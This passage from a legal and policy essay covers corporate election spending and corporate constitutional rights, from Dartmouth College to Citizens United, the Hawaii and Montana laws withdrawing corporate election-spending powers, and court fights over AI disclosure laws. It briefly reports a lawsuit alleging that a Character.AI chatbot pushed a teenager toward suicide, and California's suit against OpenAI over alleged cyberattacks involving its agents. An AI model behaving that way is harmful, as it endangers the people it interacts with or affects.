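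Individuals still spend far more than companies. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, about three-fifths of Public Citizen's total for all corporations. Half of his money went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025), 100 billionaires spent $2.6 billion in 2024, more than five times Public Citizen's corporate total for that year. Weissman (2020) testified to Congress for Public Citizen that 25 people had accounted for almost half of all super PAC spending since the ruling.

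Shareholder votes on political spending would not have limited what Musk or Brockman spent, because they used their own money. The measures that Hawaii and Montana have considered would not have limited it either, because they apply only to corporations. Yet a founder's personal money can help his company just as much as the company's own money can, and large fortunes in technology usually consist of shares whose value depends on regulation.

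Money for a candidate also doesn't guarantee the candidate's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then came out in favor of state regulation of AI. But the group may not need many votes. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that no AI law could pass without 60 votes in the Senate, which means 41 senators are enough to stop one.

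## Constitutional rights that corporations claim against regulation

Forty-one senators can block a bill in Congress, but they can't repeal a law that California has already passed. A company can still challenge that law in court by claiming that it violates the company's constitutional rights. A Supreme Court ruling in the company's favor binds every legislature in the country, whereas lobbyists may have to win their argument again whenever one legislature changes hands. *Citizens United* concerned a federal law, but it also ruled out state limits on independent expenditures, and Hawaii and Montana are now trying to limit this spending by other means.

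A lawsuit also needs fewer allies than a bill. One company can sue, and a judge has to rule on the case, whereas a legislative committee can ignore a bill. If the company loses, it has paid its lawyers and must obey a law that already applied to it. It may also gain a good deal before the final judgment, because a court can issue a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. California enacted SB 261, which requires companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change, in October 2023. An appeals court suspended it weeks before the first reports were due in January 2026, and no company has yet had to file one.

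### From Dartmouth College to Hobby Lobby

In 1816 New Hampshire passed laws to turn Dartmouth, a private college, into a public university under state control. The trustees sued and won in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), because the Supreme Court held that the college's royal charter was a contract, and the federal constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

The law professor Adam Winkler starts his history of corporate rights, *We the Corporations* (2018), in 1809, when the Supreme Court let the Bank of the United States sue Georgia's tax collectors in federal court. The justices held that a corporation was not a citizen, but that they could look through it to its members, who were. Winkler finds that courts have usually extended rights to corporations in this way. Contrary to the popular story that corporations gained rights by being treated as people, judges who insisted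 that a corporation was a separate legal person often gave it fewer rights.

The popular story of how corporations gained constitutional rights comes from *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). California let individuals subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their land but did not let railroads do so. Southern Pacific argued that this denied it the equal protection of the laws, which the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees to any "person". The Court ruled for the railroad on the narrower ground that state officials had wrongly included fences in their valuation. But the Court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, wrote in the headnote, a summary printed above the opinion, that Chief Justice Waite had said all the justices thought the amendment applied to these corporations. Quartz points out that Davis was a former railroad executive.

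The headnote probably reported what the justices believed, though some critics suspect Davis of inventing a constitutional right. In the surviving letters, Davis asked Waite whether he had recorded the remark correctly, and Waite left it to him whether to print it, since the Court had avoided the constitutional question. Within three years the Court was treating the point as settled. But no justice had given reasons for it, and Justices Black and Douglas later called for the Court to abandon it.

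Companies made far more use of the Fourteenth Amendment than the freed slaves Congress wrote it to protect. Winkler cites a 1912 count that found the Supreme Court had decided 312 cases on corporations' rights under the amendment and 28 on the rights of African Americans.

These early victories mostly protected property. Rights such as free speech came later, often through organisations with more sympathetic cases. In 1936 the Court struck down a Louisiana tax on newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Nearly all of those newspapers opposed Senator Huey Long. In 1958 the Court let the NAACP, a civil rights group organised as a nonprofit corporation, keep its membership list from Alabama. In 1976 lawyers from Public Citizen, acting for consumers who wanted to know what pharmacies charged, persuaded the Court that the First Amendment protects advertising. Businesses have relied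 on that decision ever since. In 1978 the Court protected businesses' spending on ballot measures in *Bellotti*.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court held that closely held companies, those with few owners, could claim a religious exemption from a federal rule on contraceptive coverage. The Green family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees, and objected on religious grounds to four of the contraceptives that the rule required the company's health plan to cover. The five-justice majority reasoned that protecting the company protected its owners. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the exemption would burden employees who didn't share the family's faith. The Court based its ruling on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, not the Constitution, so Congress could reverse it with an ordinary statute.

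### The rights corporations lack

Corporations can't vote, and they have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court reasoned that a state that creates a corporation may inspect its books to see whether it has exceeded its powers. The same decision gave companies some protection against unreasonable searches. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Court required a company's sole shareholder to hand over its records even though they might incriminate him.

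Corporations also do not count as citizens under the clause that stops states from discriminating against citizens of other states. The Supreme Court has upheld the federal ban on corporate contributions to candidates.

Corporations' lack of a privilege against self-incrimination matters most for regulation, because a factory owner who could refuse to produce his company's records would be very hard to police. As a result, the government can usually read a company's files, and most current litigation concerns what it can make the company publish.

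### Levels of scrutiny

Courts don't ask the same thing of every law. They apply one of several standards, and the standard depends on what the law regulates.

| Standard | Where courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Rules on conduct, such as a limit on emissions | The rule could plausibly serve a legitimate purpose |
| *Zauderer* | Orders to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The order is reasonably related to a public interest and not unduly burdensome |
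| Intermediate scrutiny | Limits on commercial speech, such as advertising | The interest is substantial, and the rule directly advances it without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that single out speech for its content or viewpoint, and orders to state an opinion | The interest is compelling, and no less restrictive rule would serve it |

*Zauderer* involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. In 1985 the Court ruled that the state could require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

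A law usually survives the first two standards and fails the last, so much of the argument is about which one applies. Lawfare warns that First Amendment doctrine is becoming less predictable and that many legislators underestimate how much the drafting of a disclosure law matters. In March 2026 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a Colorado law on what a licensed counselor may say in therapy. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the Court did so regardless of whether the state called the counselor's words conduct or treatment.

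Companies often challenge disclosure rules under the First Amendment because the rules compel them to speak. A company has almost no First Amendment argument against a limit on its smokestack emissions, but it does have one against a requirement to publish the amount it emits. Legislators often choose disclosure because it costs companies less and is easier to pass, so a mild law may be easier to challenge in court than a strict one.

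### Doctors' prescriptions and conflict minerals

Drug company sales representatives can make a better pitch to a doctor if they know what the doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies sold this prescribing information to data firms, which sold reports to the drug companies. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the information for marketing, and drug companies from using it for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

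In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law restricting the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that the law disfavored marketing and the companies that did it while letting researchers and insurers use the same data. He suggested that a state would have a better case for a broader restriction that allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, as federal medical privacy rules do.

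Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Sorrell*, considered the law an ordinary business regulation that did not seriously threaten free expression. He warned of a return to the early twentieth century, when courts struck down economic laws, including limits on working hours, in the name of liberty. The Court abandoned that doctrine in 1937, which shows that constitutional victories can be undone, but companies had benefited from it for about forty years. *Sorrell* has not had the broad effect Breyer feared, since many privacy laws remain in force. However, it established that a company can challenge a limit on its use of data as a limit on its speech.

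The dispute over conflict minerals concerned the opposite kind of rule, one that required companies to speak. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing their war partly with tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that used these metals to investigate where the metals came from. If a company couldn't rule out that the metals in a product had financed the groups, it had to state, in a report and on its website, that it had not found the product to be "DRC conflict free".

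The National Association of Manufacturers sued the Securities and Exchange Commission. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the manufacturers on the phrase in 2014, and did so again in 2015 after the full court had widened *Zauderer* in a case about meat labels. The majority held that *Zauderer* covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the phrase was controversial anyway because it implied that a company shared the blame for a war. Judge Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the phrase was a factual term defined in the law and that companies could add any explanation they liked.

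The manufacturers won less than they had asked for, since they still had to investigate and file a report. But the phrase they no longer had to use was the part shoppers would have understood at a glance.

### California's climate laws

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 261's companion law, SB 253, before he turned to AI legislation. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions in three groups. Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and customers. A carmaker's Scope 1 emissions include those from its factory boilers, while its Scope 3 emissions include the far larger amount from the exhaust of every car it sells. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling,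 Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports estimates from the court's opinion that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, but the trial judge refused to suspend either law. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, partly reversed that decision.

Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges thought the Scope 1 and 2 reports required by SB 253 were commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes their reasoning that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted studies in which mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by 7 to 8 percent. Scope 3 reports concern the conduct of other businesses,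 so the judges didn't regard them as commercial speech. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the Scope 3 requirement probably fails.

The choice of standard seems to have decided the outcome. The business groups argued that California could have estimated emissions itself instead of making companies report them. According to WilmerHale, the court rejected this argument for Scopes 1 and 2. But Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that, for Scope 3, the court counted state estimates among the less burdensome alternatives that California should have used. Unlike figures for Scopes 1 and 2, Scope 3 figures also have to come from suppliers or industry averages, and the judges doubted their accuracy.

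SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. It requires a company to predict how future laws, lawsuits and public opinion will affect its business, and the judges held that such predictions are contested opinions. According to Morrison Foerster, the court named direct regulation of emissions as a less restrictive way to reduce them. Direct regulation does restrict speech less, but a binding limit would cost most companies far more than a report.

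The ruling decides only whether to suspend the laws until trial, and the trial judge must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. It probably can, because the statute says that its other parts should survive if a court strikes one down (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have suspended all of SB 253. In his view, a company's emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

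Other industries are bringing similar cases. The same appeals court ruled in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) that Oregon could treat reports on drug prices as commercial speech. In Texas, food companies won a preliminary injunction against a warning label that cites the views of foreign regulators. The state's appeal is pending, and the Chamber has filed a brief supporting the companies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Beverage Association v. Paxton* (2026).

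### A newspaper, a shop and a conglomerate

Defenders of corporate rights argue that people should keep their rights when they organise. They apply Kennedy's point about the press in *Citizens United* to charities and unions as well. Opponents share Stevens's objections in that case and add that large firms use rights meant for people to escape regulation that voters want. The strength of these arguments depends greatly on the firm.

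The case for corporate rights is strongest for a newspaper company. Louisiana's tax shows what a government can do to papers that criticise it. The editors could still speak as individuals, but they need the company's presses and payroll to reach readers. This argument supports little beyond a right to publish, however, and in 1937 the Supreme Court held that the Associated Press had to obey labor law like any other employer. An opponent of corporate rights could also justify an exemption for newspapers on the ground that the First Amendment mentions the press separately.

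A company's rights are harder to separate from its owner's when it has only one owner. If the owner of a shop wants to support a candidate, she can pay for the advertisement herself, so a limit on the company's spending restricts her little. But if a rule requires the shop to do something, she can't personally refuse while the shop complies. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer, who worked through her own one-owner company, create websites for same-sex weddings. Even someone who thinks the Court gave too little weight to the customers can accept that the objection belonged to a real person.

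Her argument is weak because of the inconsistency that Macey and Strine criticised. She is legally separate from the shop when its creditors want payment, but treats herself and the shop as one when she claims constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held a sole owner to that separation in *Braswell* but not in *303 Creative*.

A listed conglomerate has no comparable person behind it, since its shareholders change every day and rarely agree about politics. They do have an interest in its property, since their savings would shrink if a state seized a factory without payment. But the argument that a firm has rights because of the people behind it mostly fails for speech, and it would fail more clearly for a firm run by software with no members.

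The conglomerate can still argue that speech may be useful to listeners whoever produces it, which is why the Court protected pharmacies' advertisements in 1976. But this argument supports many disclosure rules, because listeners who benefit from a company's facts also benefit when the state makes it reveal more. The argument helps the company only against an order to publish something false, misleading or merely the government's opinion. This reasoning leads roughly to the line the Ninth Circuit drew between emissions figures and climate predictions. I think Scope 3 figures are closer to the factual side than the court allowed, though, because even a rough estimate of emissions is an estimate of a fact.

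### What AI developers have claimed so far

AI companies have claimed free speech rights over both their models' output and the disclosures the law requires of them. A judge considered the first kind of claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had pushed him to kill himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

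In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, as quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, but she did not rule that it isn't. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. This audience argument could protect chatbots even if nobody is speaking through them.

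The AEI article argues that AI output is protected speech, and that this protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence. The law professor Peter Salib, whose view Quartz summarises, argues that it is not protected, because nobody expresses anything when a model generates text. Salib seems right about a chatbot improvising with a stranger. His argument is weaker where developers have trained a model to take a particular position, because they chose roughly what it would say.

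The case won't resolve the question, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), and the judge dismissed the suit. A company that expects many similar cases has an interest in settling those most likely to set a bad precedent for it, although there were other obvious reasons to settle this one.

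Anthropic has made a third kind of claim in its dispute with the Pentagon. Quartz reports that Anthropic argues in one of its suits that forcing a company to build tools it finds unconscionable is compelled speech.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, brought the leading case on disclosure, a challenge to California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it, but it needn't list individual works. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

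xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On trade secrets, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains, he found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to separate them from common knowledge in the field. On speech, he held that the summaries were commercial, because they help customers choose between models. xAI also said that California wanted to influence what Grok says by exposing the data behind it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the judge's answer that nothing in the statute suggests this.

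The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed skeptical and cited the court's decisions on drug prices and climate. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), they had published no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. xAI's position looks weak under the climate ruling because a summary of training data describes the developer's own operations, as Scope 1 emissions figures do. Its best hope is probably that the Supreme Court will adopt Judge Bennett's view.

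SB 53 could be more vulnerable than AB 2013. The incident reports it requires are factual, but large developers must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Such an assessment is partly a prediction, like the ones that led a court to block SB 261. California could answer that a developer only has to describe its own procedures for its own product and doesn't have to take a side in a public controversy. The same question would apply to New York's amended RAISE Act.

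## Hawaii and Montana: denying corporations the power to spend on elections

Companies often win constitutional cases because judges start from a right the company already has and ask whether the state has a good enough reason to limit it. In 2026 Hawaii and Montana passed laws meant to keep judges from reaching that question. Under both laws, the state no longer gives corporations the power to spend money on elections. Supporters argue that a company can't have a right to do something it has no power to do.

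The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, published this theory in September 2025. The Center's slogan on its series page, *The Corporate Power Reset*, is "It's not regulation, it's redefinition". The theory's author, Tom Moore, had been chief of staff to a member of the Federal Election Commission. He explained the theory again in *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee* (2026).

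### Powers and rights

A state gives a company the power to own land, and the company's constitutional rights then stop the state from taking the land without paying for it. If a state had never let companies own land, they would have none to lose. Moore applies the same reasoning to election spending:

1. A corporation has only the powers that state law gives it, as Chief Justice Marshall held in *Dartmouth College*.
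2. A state that has reserved the right to change its corporate law can withdraw a power from existing companies at any time, for any reason.
3. A state may hold companies formed elsewhere to the same limits as its own.
4. A constitutional right protects only what a company has the power to do.
5. Therefore a state that stops granting the power to spend on elections doesn't infringe the right that *Citizens United* recognised.

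The first two premises have good support. In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882), the Supreme Court held that if a legislature has reserved the power to change a corporation's charter, it can do so without giving a reason. Delaware already denies one kind of corporation, the private foundation, the power to spend on elections.

Moore defends the fourth premise by comparing companies to people, who have no power to fly and so couldn't use a right to fly even if the Supreme Court announced one. But people can't fly because of their anatomy, whereas a company would lose the power to spend on elections because a legislature took it away, and the First Amendment limits what legislatures can do.

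### The old doctrine of acts beyond a company's powers

The theory revives the doctrine of *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". Early American legislatures granted charters one at a time, often for public works. If a company did something its charter didn't allow, the act was void, and the state could ask a court to dissolve the company. In 1890 a New York sugar refiner lost its charter for joining a monopoly. Moore quotes the law professor John Coates, who points out that no charter in force when the states ratified the First Amendment authorised political speech as a business activity.

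By the 1850s, many states let people form a company by filing papers, and later laws let companies pursue any lawful business. This left little outside a company's powers, and the rule that voided acts beyond those powers fell out of use. Modern statutes, such as Delaware's, usually let an unauthorised act stand. Hawaii and Montana have brought back the older rule only for election spending. Under it, if a company buys a campaign advertisement on credit, the television station may be unable to enforce payment.

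### Hawaii's Act 11

Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to Ballotpedia, the House voted 50 to 1 for the bill. The state attorney general's office had opposed it, arguing in part that it would be difficult and costly to defend in court (Hawaii Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics*, 2026).

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) covers business corporations, limited liability companies, limited partnerships, nonprofits, credit unions and cooperatives. These entities can still own property, make contracts and sue, but they lose the power to pay or give anything of value, directly or indirectly, to support or oppose a candidate, a party or a certified ballot question. A company therefore can't buy a campaign advertisement or pay a super PAC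 to buy one.

News stories, commentary and editorials are exempt unless a candidate, party or political committee owns or controls the outlet, so a newspaper company can still endorse a candidate for governor. People can pool their own money in political committees, which may keep spending if they exist only for campaigning and claim no corporate privilege except limited liability.

Companies formed in other states face the same limits. Any company that finances election activity in Hawaii counts as doing business there, even if its only connection to the state is one television advertisement. The attorney general or the state's commerce director can suspend a violator's authority to operate, bar it from state contracts, revoke its state tax exemption or dissolve it. The Act doesn't tie the penalty to the amount spent, so officials would have to decide whether a small advertisement deserved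 a warning or dissolution.

If a final judgment limits the rule for out-of-state companies, even for one company, the whole Act becomes invalid. Legislators presumably didn't want mainland companies to spend freely in Hawaii while local ones could not. Under another clause, if a court strikes down some other provision in a way that would let an entity spend on elections again, the state's grant of powers to that class of entities also lapses. Read literally, this clause could take away the power of Hawaii's corporations to own property because they won a lawsuit over advertising. Judges might refuse to apply it on the ground that it punishes companies for asserting a right.

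### Montana's I-194

The Montana campaign began with a proposed constitutional amendment declaring that an artificial person "exists only by grant of the state", according to the text reproduced in the Montana Supreme Court's *Opinion and Order* (2026). The campaign then turned to an ordinary statute, I-194, which legislators can amend or repeal. The court rejected a lawsuit against I-194 on April 1, according to KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics* (2026). Voters approved the statute on November 3 with nearly two-thirds of the vote, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

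The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* contains the initiative's full text. Like Act 11, the initiative covers nonprofits, partnerships and trade associations as well as business corporations, and it reaches out-of-state companies that finance campaigns in Montana. It also exempts news and political committees. The ballot summary also lists "public corporations" as exempt, meaning public bodies rather than companies listed on a stock exchange.

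The Montana measure's main penalty, unlike Hawaii's, is that an entity that spends on an election forfeits all the privileges that exist only because Montana law grants them, including limited liability. If a hardware company in Billings paid $500 for a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate for mayor, its owners could in principle become liable for all its debts. To recover its privileges, the company would have to give up an amount equal to everything it had spent on the election and certify that it would comply in future.

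This penalty is less clear for companies formed elsewhere, because I-194 doesn't affect privileges granted by other states. A Delaware company would keep its limited liability. The ballot summary describes the penalty as the loss of "all privileges to do business in Montana", but the statute's list of forfeited privileges doesn't include permission to do business. The list isn't exhaustive, so a court might read that permission into it.

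### Does I-194 cover federal elections?

Accounts of I-194 differ on whether it covers federal elections. The text bars spending for or against a candidate, party or committee "in an election held in this state" and doesn't limit the ban to state offices. An election for a US Senate seat from Montana is held in the state, so the text covers it.

Montana may not be able to enforce I-194 in federal elections, because the Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state laws on those elections. Supporters could reply that I-194 is a corporate law that only defines what companies can do, but that would be hard to maintain because the clause in question is about candidates, parties and political committees.

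Act 11 seems to be narrower. It uses the definition of a candidate in Hawaii's election code, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) describes the law as covering state elections and ballot initiatives.

### The ban that fell in 2012

Montana had banned corporate election spending before. Its Corrupt Practices Act of 1912, passed when copper companies dominated the state's politics, barred corporations from using their own funds to influence state candidate elections. After *Citizens United*, Montana's highest court upheld the ban, reasoning that the state's history of corruption justified it.

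In *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four without hearing argument. It held that *Citizens United* applied to Montana's law (KPAX, *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*). Steve Bullock, who defended the ban as attorney general and later became governor, endorsed I-194, according to Ballotpedia.

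The 1912 law forbade companies to use a power they had, so Montana had to justify the restriction. I-194 withdraws the power itself, which in Moore's view requires no justification. The practical effect is the same on a company that wants to buy an advertisement, but I-194 also covers ballot measures, where *Bellotti* protects corporate spending.

### Can a state avoid a right by withholding a power?

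The challengers' best precedent is *Citizens United*, where the Court rejected the argument that a state may limit corporate speech in return for advantages such as limited liability. Moore replies that every modern case involved companies with broad powers, so the Court has never decided whether a state must grant the power to spend. He cites a footnote by Justice Scalia, who wrote that old limits on corporate powers had no bearing on spending that a charter authorised. Moore infers that the First Amendment doesn't protect spending that a charter doesn't authorise, but this doesn't follow, because Scalia was writing only about authorised spending.

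Justice Rehnquist made an argument close to Moore's in his *Bellotti* dissent, which no other justice joined. Relying on *Dartmouth College*, he argued that a state-created company has only the rights its charter confers or its business requires, and that these need not include political speech.

Another objection is that a state may not grant a benefit on condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right, even if the state could have withheld the benefit altogether. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), for example, the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't revoke an out-of-state company's licence for taking a dispute to federal court. Stephen Bainbridge, the law professor whose writings influenced Delaware's SB 21, thinks that corporate law allows a state to limit corporate powers as these laws do, but that the laws would fail under this doctrine.

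Moore answers that a person who forms a company gives up nothing, because she can still spend her own money on politics. He compares the laws to the rule upheld in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which barred clinics from using federal family-planning grants for abortion-related activities. But the comparison favors the challengers, because the clinics could still pay for those activities with other money, while companies in Hawaii and Montana couldn't spend any of their own money on elections.

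Hawaii's legislature makes a similar comparison in the Act, noting that courts have upheld the federal ban on electioneering by tax-exempt charities. But a charity can campaign if it gives up its tax exemption, while a company under Act 11 would have to become a political committee to do so. In *Citizens United*, Kennedy did not accept a PAC as a substitute for a company's own speech.

The most serious difficulty is how much else Moore's fourth premise would allow a state to do. If constitutional rights protect only what a company has the power to do, a state could withhold from newspaper companies the power to criticise the governor. Both laws exempt news, but legislators and voters chose that exemption, and Moore's argument doesn't require it. He could reply that a state may withhold powers only if it doesn't single out particular opinions. But then the First Amendment would limit which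 powers a state can withhold, and a court would have to decide whether it also protects the power to spend on elections.

The theory is weakest for out-of-state companies. Moore relies on *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), which allowed states to keep companies formed elsewhere from acting within their borders in ways contrary to state policy. But a Delaware company that only buys one advertisement in Honolulu gets its powers from Delaware and nothing from Hawaii, so Hawaii can't plausibly claim to be declining to grant it a power. Hawaii's legislators nevertheless made the whole Act depend on the clause covering out-of-state companies.

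Moore also argues that federal courts could offer no remedy, because they can strike words from a statute but can't write new corporate powers into it. But a judge could leave companies free to spend by blocking the penalties, without changing the corporate code. According to the Grassroot Institute of Hawaii's *Act 11*, its lawsuit seeks an order that stops officials from enforcing the law.

### Charities, unions and school levies

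The Montana plaintiffs say that I-194 is so vague that they can't tell what it forbids (Thomas 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*). They publish legislator scorecards and analyses of proposed laws, and fear that these could count as support for a candidate or a ballot measure. Kendall Cotton, who runs one of the plaintiff groups, told Jamba that even a Facebook post about a measure could bring penalties (*Federal lawsuit challenges Montana's new I-194 before Jan. 1*). Jeff Mangan, who founded the campaign for I-194, had argued in a newspaper column that companies could still educate the public about local issues but couldn't use corporate funds to campaign.

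Mangan's distinction will be hard to apply. An organisation pays for an employee's post through her salary but pays nothing for a volunteer's, and I-194 covers spending "anything of value". The scorecards might qualify as exempt commentary, since Montana's exemption isn't limited to media outlets, whereas Hawaii's covers broadcasters, newspapers, magazines, blogs and other periodicals. Courts or state regulations could settle some of these questions, but until then the penalties might make small groups cautious.

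Neither law exempts charities or unions. A union organised as a nonprofit corporation couldn't spend its funds against a ballot measure that cut its members' pay, although the members could form a committee and raise money separately. The head of the chamber of commerce in Kalispell, Montana, worried that the chamber couldn't support a local school levy like one held in 2025. Supporters of such laws reply that small business owners can campaign more effectively as individuals if large corporations can't outspend them.

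The group that organised opposition to I-194 also complained that the initiative leaves wealthy individuals free to spend without limit, much as Kennedy had objected to the federal ban. The objection has some force, because a state that says it wants to protect elections from wealth must explain why it restricts charities but not billionaires. Moore's theory avoids that problem only if courts accept that states need not justify the restriction.

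### The lawsuits

The Grassroot Institute, a Hawaii think tank, sued over Act 11 on June 5, 2026, and the US Chamber of Commerce filed its own suit on September 24. Both are seeking a preliminary injunction from federal judge Leslie Kobayashi, who is hearing both cases. She heard argument in the Grassroot case on October 13, including on the state's motion to dismiss. She later cancelled a November 19 hearing in the Chamber's case and decided to rule from the written arguments.

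On November 13 the court refused to accept a brief supporting the law from its sponsor, Senator Karl Rhoads, and other lawmakers and legal experts. The judge had not ruled on either injunction by then, according to Wing (2026), *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, which a group that supports the law publishes. If the Chamber won a final judgment against the rule for out-of-state companies, even one that applied only to the Chamber, the entire Act would become invalid.

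Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, whose office had opposed the bill, is leaving in December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?* (2026), a November 29 column, Beth Fukumoto urged state senators to ask Lopez's proposed successor, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the law.

Less than 48 hours after the vote in Montana, the Frontier Institute, its advocacy arm, two family-policy groups and the state Republican Party sued in federal court to block I-194 before it takes effect. The measure makes Attorney General Austin Knudsen responsible for enforcing it, but on November 16 he said his office wouldn't defend it (Ambarian 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). The lawyers for the I-194 campaign may have to ask to defend it themselves.

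Hawaii and Montana are likely to lose if the courts follow existing precedent, since the Supreme Court has generally given more weight to a law's effect on speech than to its form. But the justices have not decided this question directly, and an appeal could let them do so. Legislators in more than a dozen other states introduced similar bills in 2026, though KTVU reported in May that none had advanced.

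### What the laws would leave alone

Even if courts uphold both laws, companies could lobby as much as before. Neither law would stop a bank from drafting a bill, as Citigroup did, or a company from threatening to reincorporate. Both laws let a company sue, so companies could still challenge regulations on constitutional grounds.

Companies could also help put a measure on the ballot in Montana, because I-194 seems to cover spending only after officials have certified a question or submitted it to voters. In a campaign like the one for California's Proposition 22, companies could write the measure and pay people to collect signatures, but they would have to stop funding the campaign once the measure qualified.

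Both laws cover companies that finance election spending indirectly, which might include a company that gives to a national super PAC. But if Coinbase gives the super PAC Fairshake $25 million and Fairshake later spends $1 million in Montana, state officials would struggle to determine whether Coinbase paid for any of it, because Fairshake mixes gifts from companies and individuals.

The largest gap in both laws is that they don't limit political money from individuals such as Musk and Brockman. Under I-194, a founder who wanted to influence a Montana election could sell some of his shares and give the proceeds to a super PAC. The Center for American Progress recognizes this gap, and its paper *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs* proposes a second reform alongside the limit on corporate powers.

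## Whether an AI-run firm could lobby, donate and sue under present law

Hawaii's Act 11 and Montana's I-194 apply to companies regardless of who manages them, so they would also bind a company run by software. Federal law has no special rules for such a company. Its ability to lobby, donate to candidates or sue depends on statutes written with human managers in mind, and on who owns the company and who instructs the software.

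### Four cases

| Case | Who decides | Who acts in law |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run firm using AI tools | Directors and officers, with help from software | The firm |
| AI agent acting for a human client | The client sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps | The client |
| AI-run firm with human owners | Mainly AI systems | The firm |
| Ownerless entity | Software, under the founding documents | The entity, if a court accepts that it exists |

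The owners of an AI-run firm may take no part in its decisions, but they can replace the software or close the firm, which nobody has the right to do in an ownerless entity.

The AI system itself never appears in the last column. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law classes AI systems as objects, like cars or pets, wherever it has settled the matter, so someone else is responsible for what they do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also describes the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents.

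Finding that responsible person may be hard. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not whose legal authority it acted under. A senator's aide who gets an email from an agent may not be able to tell which of the four cases applies.

### A company with no members

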